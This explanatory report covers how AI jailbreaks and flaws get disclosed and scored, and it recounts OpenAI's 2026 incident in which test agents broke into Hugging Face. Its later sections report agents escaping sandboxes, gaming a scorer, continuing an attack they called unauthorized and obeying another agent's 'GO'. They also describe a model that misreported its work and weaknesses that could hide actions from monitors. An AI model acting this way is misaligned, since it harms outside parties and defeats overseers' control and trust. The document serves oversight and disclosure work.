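Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In August 2026 they found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, both companies required researchers to apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks that the company had already fixed.

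Other companies offered less. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, and the company may have acted on the email without answering. Companies may avoid replying for fear of lawsuits, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

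Anthropic's new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 comes much closer to normal software practice. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same problem. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company started the programme because the government had suspended the model, not because cyber jailbreaks are worse than biological ones.

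The 2025 proposal *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a shared way of passing reports to everyone affected. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre, then helped build a tool that provides the standard reports and a shared way to pass them on. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 people from 32 organisations.

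The 12 reporting systems collected very different information. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said that to fix a flaw they needed to know the model, its version, how the user had accessed it and the user's location, but most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. People filing reports wanted short forms.

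FLARE-AI is designed to suit both groups by letting the first answers determine the later questions, and it requires only six fields. It then turns the answers into a standard file, which the reporter can download or send to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC helped to develop it. That is more than most proposals in this field have achieved, but it doesn't oblige developers to act on the reports they receive. The tool also can't provide the legal protection proposed in the 2025 paper, and a researcher who probes a model for harmful answers may still be breaking the developer's terms of use.

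### Where the software rules stop fitting

A developer may try in good faith to reproduce a real flaw and fail. If a jailbreak works 30 percent of the time, a developer who tries it five times has about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of seeing every attempt fail. With 20 attempts, the chance drops to less than 0.1 percent. A useful report therefore has to give a success rate and the number of attempts, whereas a Heartbleed report needed only one request and the memory it returned.

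For this reason Cattell and colleagues proposed requiring reports about models to meet a statistical standard, with an automated system to help reproduce them. They also recognised that some failures are unacceptable even once, so somebody has to decide case by case whether one bad answer counts as a flaw or as an expected mistake. Lohn and Hoffman's 2022 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had recommended that finders supply a working attack where possible, because defenders often have no other way to tell whether their own model has the vulnerability.

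The CVE system defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, so it excludes flaws that involve no attacker. Even when there is an attacker, the system fits machine learning badly. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues pointed to only two CVE numbers that MITRE had recognised for machine learning systems. When researchers found a way to get malicious programs past a detector made by the security company Cylance, CERT published a note about it, but the problem never received a CVE number.

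Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is a proposal to judge a model against its developer's own description of what the model is for. Under that rule, someone could have reported GPT-4o's flattery as a flaw in April 2025, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. A developer could describe its model so vaguely that nothing counts as a flaw, so the proposal adds common but unplanned uses to the description over time and has an independent panel settle disputes. Longpre and colleagues drew on this work for their own definition of a flaw. The panel, and a public catalogue of AI flaws equivalent to CVE, would require much more of developers, because they would have to accept outside judgement.

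Even with a catalogue, it isn't obvious what a single entry should cover. If a researcher finds that a model will answer forbidden requests when they are presented as part of a novel, each request could count as a separate flaw, or all of them could count as one. Counting the technique as one flaw seems more sensible, and 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, scores jailbreaks this way. Its formula gives 25 percent of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15 percent to the share of models, 30 percent to how many subjects the technique works on, and 30 percent to the quality of the answers. In the example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and gets answers of 80 percent quality scores 6.95 out of 10.

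This measures how widely a jailbreak works, but not how much the model's answers would help a criminal who already has a search engine and other models.

The 0DIN example also shows why reporting a flaw to only one developer is often a mistake. When several products contain the same faulty library, as with OpenSSL, its maintainers can write one patch for all of them, but developers whose models share a jailbreak each have to make and test their own fix. If the finder publishes when the first developer is ready, the others' users are exposed. If the finder waits for the slowest, one developer can hold up publication. A non-disclosure agreement may even prevent the finder from warning the other developers.

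Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to handle such cases, much as CERT/CC has done for software since 1988. It would grade each report, notify all the affected developers and the relevant authorities at the same time, and set a deadline for repairs. It would also publish how long each developer took, which outsiders can't currently measure. Parts of such a system already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, has an arrangement for members to share information about jailbreaks, although the public can't see how much they use it. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to take part in a federal vulnerability clearinghouse established by a presidential order in June 2026.

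Deciding when to close a report is probably the hardest part of vulnerability disclosure to apply to AI. Outsiders could check the Heartbleed patch by reading the code. A developer that repairs a hosted model can offer only test results from before and after the change, and outsiders can't rerun the earlier tests. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that disclosures should put more emphasis on mitigations, which make a flaw harder to exploit, than on patches. A sensible closing statement would therefore give the success rates of the reported technique and its variants before and after the change, preferably measured by someone other than the developer. Anthropic has offered to let the government run such tests on its new safeguards.

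Lohn and Hoffman also expected responsibility to move from vendors to users, since vendors would often be unable to secure their models. So far, this hasn't happened with hosted language models. Anthropic changed its filter for all its customers, who could not have changed it themselves. The prediction fits open-weight models much better, because whoever runs a copy has to add the safeguards.

### Scoring the Amazon report

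When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the two sides had no common way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed four criteria on 30 June 2026 and published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, after the model returned. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Breadth is how many tasks or targets the same technique works on. Ease of weaponization is how easily an attacker can turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

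The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. People can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of the other three criteria.

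The table applies the draft to the jailbreak that Amazon reported, using only Anthropic's account of it. The scores are an illustration, not Anthropic's.

| Criterion | Anthropic's account | Probable score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could reproduce the one exploit | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several vulnerabilities | Above 0 |
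| Ease of weaponization | No information on how much skill or how many attempts it took | Unclear |
| Discoverability | Researchers found it within three days of release, and a trusted company reported it | Low if it stayed confidential, higher if others could easily find it |

The result is CJS-0 regardless of the last three rows. The Trump administration would dispute the first row, because its claim that the technique opened up Mythos 5's full cyber abilities would put the capability gain at or near the maximum of 4. The scale therefore narrows the disagreement to how much capability the technique adds, which both sides could test. That is useful, but it would not have settled the matter in June, because the two sides disagreed about that question.

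The scale also separates whether a safeguard failed from how much the failure helped an attacker. In the same document, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's filters should block, and in one case Amazon's technique produced code demonstrating an exploit. A safeguard therefore failed, even though the failure scores zero for severity. An official concerned with whether the safeguards worked and a company concerned with what an attacker gained could both have been right.

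Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes its severity depend on what else attackers can use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect the vulnerability. That is reasonable for a single jailbreak. But suppose five developers release equally capable models and attackers can get past the safeguards on all of them. Each developer could then argue that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing to the other four, and all five would score zero even though attackers had gained a great deal.

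Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the draft but objected to developers grading reports about their own models, since a low grade protects a company's reputation. The rule against lowering a score helps only a little, because a developer that chooses which rival models to compare with its own has a lot of influence over the score before the rule applies.

The proposal has spread beyond Anthropic. The Frontier Model Forum has published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It scores four criteria from 0 to 3, all very similar to those in the proposal, and also lets capability gain limit the final rating. A 3 for capability gain means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards, which is roughly what the administration claimed about Fable 5. A 0 means that the developer's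 ordinary policies can deal with the jailbreak, not that the developer should ignore it.

Anthropic helped to found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the new draft was based on the company's. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to provide a common method for judging attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards. It would therefore not help someone reporting flattery or social bias.

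### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Software's own disclosure system is also under strain, partly because of AI models. At first the problem was mostly worthless reports. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended its cash rewards for vulnerability reports because of too many machine-written reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. The reports then improved, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main maintainers of the Linux kernel, said the change from junk to real findings took about a month.

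Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to its strongest models so that they can find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers do. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that more than 40 large technology companies joined at the start, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. In a blog post that leaked beforehand, Anthropic had warned of models that exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, which gives some idea of how many one well-staffed project may have to handle.

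Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers. Suppose a project's maintainers can repair ten vulnerabilities a week and normally receive eight reports. If AI tools raise that to twenty, the backlog grows by ten a week. After 13 weeks it reaches 130, and a new report has to wait 13 weeks, or about 90 days. From then on, maintainers who take reports in order will miss every 90-day disclosure deadline. If finders publish anyway, attackers learn about unpatched vulnerabilities.

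Maintainers could deal with the most severe flaws first, which makes accurate severity scores more valuable. They could also use AI models to write patches, though someone still has to check that each patch fixes the flaw and breaks nothing else. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits to Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Some of the credits will presumably pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws. But a volunteer who has to review the results may need time more than access to a model.

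Longer deadlines would ease the maintainers' work but leave users exposed for longer. Waiting is also becoming riskier because two people using similar models are more likely to find the same vulnerability, so a private report may not stay secret for 90 days. Publishing a patch also gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes, which Anthropic cites as one reason for blocking Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

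### A legal duty to report

European law now sets some deadlines for reporting vulnerabilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software sold in the EU. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Act would require manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. Most of the Act's duties start in December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and don't automatically become public.

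The Act covers AI models only in part. It generally treats a hosted model used only through a website as a service rather than a product. It does cover remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs to work, so if a phone app depends on its developer's own model, the Act could cover the model's servers. It is less clear whether the Act covers downloadable weights, partly because it has lighter rules for free and open-source software and partly because its definition of software refers to computer code.

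The duty to report also depends on the type of flaw. It applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. A hidden instruction in an email that makes an AI assistant send out a user's private files would probably qualify. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the person using it is often a paying customer who gets a forbidden answer from an account they are allowed to use. GPT-4o's flattery would not qualify, however many people it affected, because it involved no attacker.

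## OpenAI's agents in 2026: harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents are copies of a language model that work through a task on their own with tools such as a command line. OpenAI was running a large number of them, and the harm came mainly through a model that it never meant to release. The trouble with GPT-4o, Waymo's cars and Fable 5, by contrast, began after a release, and Europe's new reporting duty covers products already on the market.

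### The break-in

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks, each requiring a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards to find the limits of what its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access. The agents got around this isolation and left messages for one another on a shared internal service.

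*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Greenblatt estimates that roughly 5 percent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, and nearly all the rest from the unreleased model.

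The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but expected the scorer to disqualify them for using it. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

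At least some of the agents were aware of the limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then argued for continuing. Other agents refused to take part.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained keys to several of its internal systems. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

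The incident probably meets the fifth condition, that the harm done in the meantime must be bearable. Hugging Face could replace its keys, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. But no patch can take back the copied code, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test. The agents also had administrator-level access to some of its production systems, and the damage seems to have stayed small largely because they were looking for clues about a scorer. Agents with a different goal could have used the same access to do far more harm.

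### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents first left notes for one another on 12 May and reached the internet by 26 May. Around that time an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the shared service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

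So people at OpenAI noticed the flaw, as the first condition requires, but the managers who could have acted on it did not understand what the messages meant. The July repair failed the third condition, that the fix must hold, because it closed specific holes but did not address the agents' tendency to look for new ones.

Even delivering the fix took longer than one might expect, given that OpenAI ran every copy itself. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the whole family of internal models, but they found another version on 29 July.

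OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but the test did not include them. Customers were therefore using better-protected models than OpenAI's own researchers were. A developer that assumes danger starts at release will put its protections there. That made sense for SQL Server, which could not harm anyone from inside Microsoft's test laboratory.

OpenAI now says its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Under the new rules, an alert should go out within 30 minutes of the system detecting something serious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A response within an hour is fast enough when the warning comes a day ahead, but too slow if the attack itself is the first sign. In this case, the agents had some of Hugging Face's secrets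 three minutes after they uploaded the file for their first successful attack on it.

### From a two-week pause to a shelved model

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then cleared each kind of work separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses reward signals, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new safety and security requirements in place.

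The incident was only one of the reasons. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached Critical. But Astra was the first model to get that rating, so the rule had not applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face.

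OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. It held back the advanced cyber functions, giving them first to a small group of testers and planning to offer them later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

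OpenAI warned that the safeguards may also stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Like Anthropic with Fable 5's biology filter, OpenAI made the safeguards strict at first and planned to loosen them later.

On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed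 training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

Late in September OpenAI also shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had regressed. She said it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

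OpenAI told the newspaper that this was a separate case from the models whose training it had paused. The company hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. It has therefore cancelled a release without abandoning the model, much as a software vendor might hold back a bad build.

### The part that software practice could handle

Much of what went wrong in July was a failure of ordinary computer security. A shared service had vulnerabilities, many tasks used the same password, and nobody was watching the right logs. OpenAI responded in the usual way. It reported the first vulnerability to the service's maker on 6 July, blocked the affected routes, and later replaced or isolated the services that agents could reach.

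The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's tests in September found a vulnerability in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release a new version at the time, so the patch had not reached users. They have since released one.

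Missing monitoring is also a familiar problem with a known solution. OpenAI now requires automatic checks on the actions and written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it requires them whenever the model uses tools. The checks use roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company under competitive pressure may be tempted to turn them off to save computing power, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to verify that they stay on.

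These repairs have had problems. OpenAI described stronger network isolation on 18 August, but a configuration error still let a model out a month later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

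Barring internet access during training is probably the most promising change, because OpenAI no longer has to decide correctly which connections are safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company cuts the entire training cluster off from the internet and repeatedly has its strongest models try to get out. Isolation doesn't protect the networks and services inside the cluster, and it can't be maintained once a model goes to customers who want it to use the internet.

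### The model's habit of going too far

A perfect sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but the model would have been just as inclined to exceed its authorisation. When ordinary software exceeds its permissions, the cause is usually an attacker or a bug. These agents exceeded theirs while looking for other ways to complete a task after they met an obstacle.

OpenAI traced this habit to training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI also believes the agents learned to use improvised message boards partly because it had trained models to cooperate through an official channel. As with GPT-4o's thumbs-up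 signal, training rewarded behaviour OpenAI didn't want.

This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes only from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned remedies would work.

OpenAI's remedy is more training, with graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. The graders reward the agent for saying that a task is broken, or for stopping. OpenAI is also teaching models to distrust instructions from other agents. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, but ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

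OpenAI tested the result with traps built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, although OpenAI designed its own test around a failure it already knew about.

But a rate near zero may still be too high for this kind of flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and one of them started the main message board. If only one agent in 10,000 had such a tendency, a run of 20,000 would include two on average. Testers would need about 30,000 tests without a single attempt to rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence, by the same arithmetic as for jailbreaks.

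The improvement also didn't last into the next version. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but before the end of the month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model exceeded its scope. More training on the same base model may well correct that, since researchers have reduced similar flaws in experiments. OpenAI will then have to show that the training reduced the model's underlying tendency to exceed its scope, as well as its score on the tests that caught the problem.

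### Proof before training

In September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system. OpenAI's proposal would require the argument earlier, when the system is only partly trained. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

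Under ship-then-patch, a product stays in use until someone finds a serious enough defect. OpenAI's staff treated the ExploitGym run the same way on 27 June, letting it continue because nobody had shown that it should stop. Requiring a safety case would reverse this default, so the run would stop unless someone could show that it was safe to continue.

A safety case for training might claim that a model cannot cause serious harm outside the laboratory because it is unlikely to try to get out, the sandbox will probably hold if it does, and monitors will catch it if the sandbox fails. If, to use invented numbers, the sandbox fails in one attempt out of 100 and the monitors miss one escape in ten, then one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. This calculation assumes that the monitors work equally well against the attempts that beat the sandbox. But a model clever enough to get out may also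 be better at hiding, and if the monitors miss half of those escapes, one attempt in 200 succeeds unnoticed. The weakness that METR and Redwood Research reported in October, which could have hidden hundreds of actions, is a reason to take the higher figure seriously.

If OpenAI had written a safety case on 7 July, before it restarted the tests, it would have written in the section on isolation that engineers had rebuilt the shared service and blocked the known routes. That section would have been wrong within about a day, and OpenAI could not have listed vulnerabilities that nobody had discovered. But in the section on monitoring, it would have had to admit that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests. A reviewer might also have asked why agents had been leaving each other messages since May. A safety case is therefore much more reliable for exposing a missing protection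 than for proving that a protection will hold.

The evidence is also indirect, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Developers have to argue from earlier models and smaller training runs, as OpenAI did while it held back its largest run in August. A new ability that appears halfway through training could undermine the argument, so the developer would have to repeat its tests during the run.

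By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before it could move from there to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Without an outside judge, OpenAI still decides whether its own safety cases are good enough. thezvi thought these measures would be a vast improvement on current practice if fully implemented, but wasn't sure they would be enough.

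### Planning the retreat in advance

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams accept that some dangers will become apparent only after release, and set out how a developer could prepare to restrict or withdraw a model. The measures range from limiting certain users or functions to shutting the model down. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams and incident plans beforehand, and warn customers about possible restrictions.

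OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber functions would fit easily into that framework, although OpenAI applied them at launch instead of waiting for a problem. The Hugging Face incident fits less well, because the model had no customers whose access OpenAI could restrict. Most of the preparation would still have helped, because on 27 June the on-call staff had to judge an unfamiliar situation without clear rules for escalating it. OpenAI has since been writing rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company.

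A safety case should reduce how often a company has to pull back, and a correction plan limits the damage when the safety case is wrong. Given how quickly the 7 July version would have failed, a developer probably shouldn't rely on a safety case without a correction plan.

### Is this correction working?

OpenAI views its pauses more favourably. On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that pausing and repairing its long-running internal model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. An employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a popular internal system even though this slowed its own work. In September Altman described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users.

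OpenAI has become better at correction, if correction means noticing a flaw and giving up something to deal with it. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. In September 2026 it stopped a flagship release because of bad test results, and the public never received the flawed model. It also delayed its most valuable training runs, published embarrassing details and let outsiders read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts.

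In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi gave credit for the July pause but argued that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The worry is that each repair removes the visible failures but not the tendency that caused them, and that a more capable model will eventually act on that tendency in a way nobody can undo. One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

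The evidence supports OpenAI more on GPT-6.1 Astra than on its research systems. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, a figure that was not public when it first described the July incident. Its staff had seen warning signs in May, but the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.
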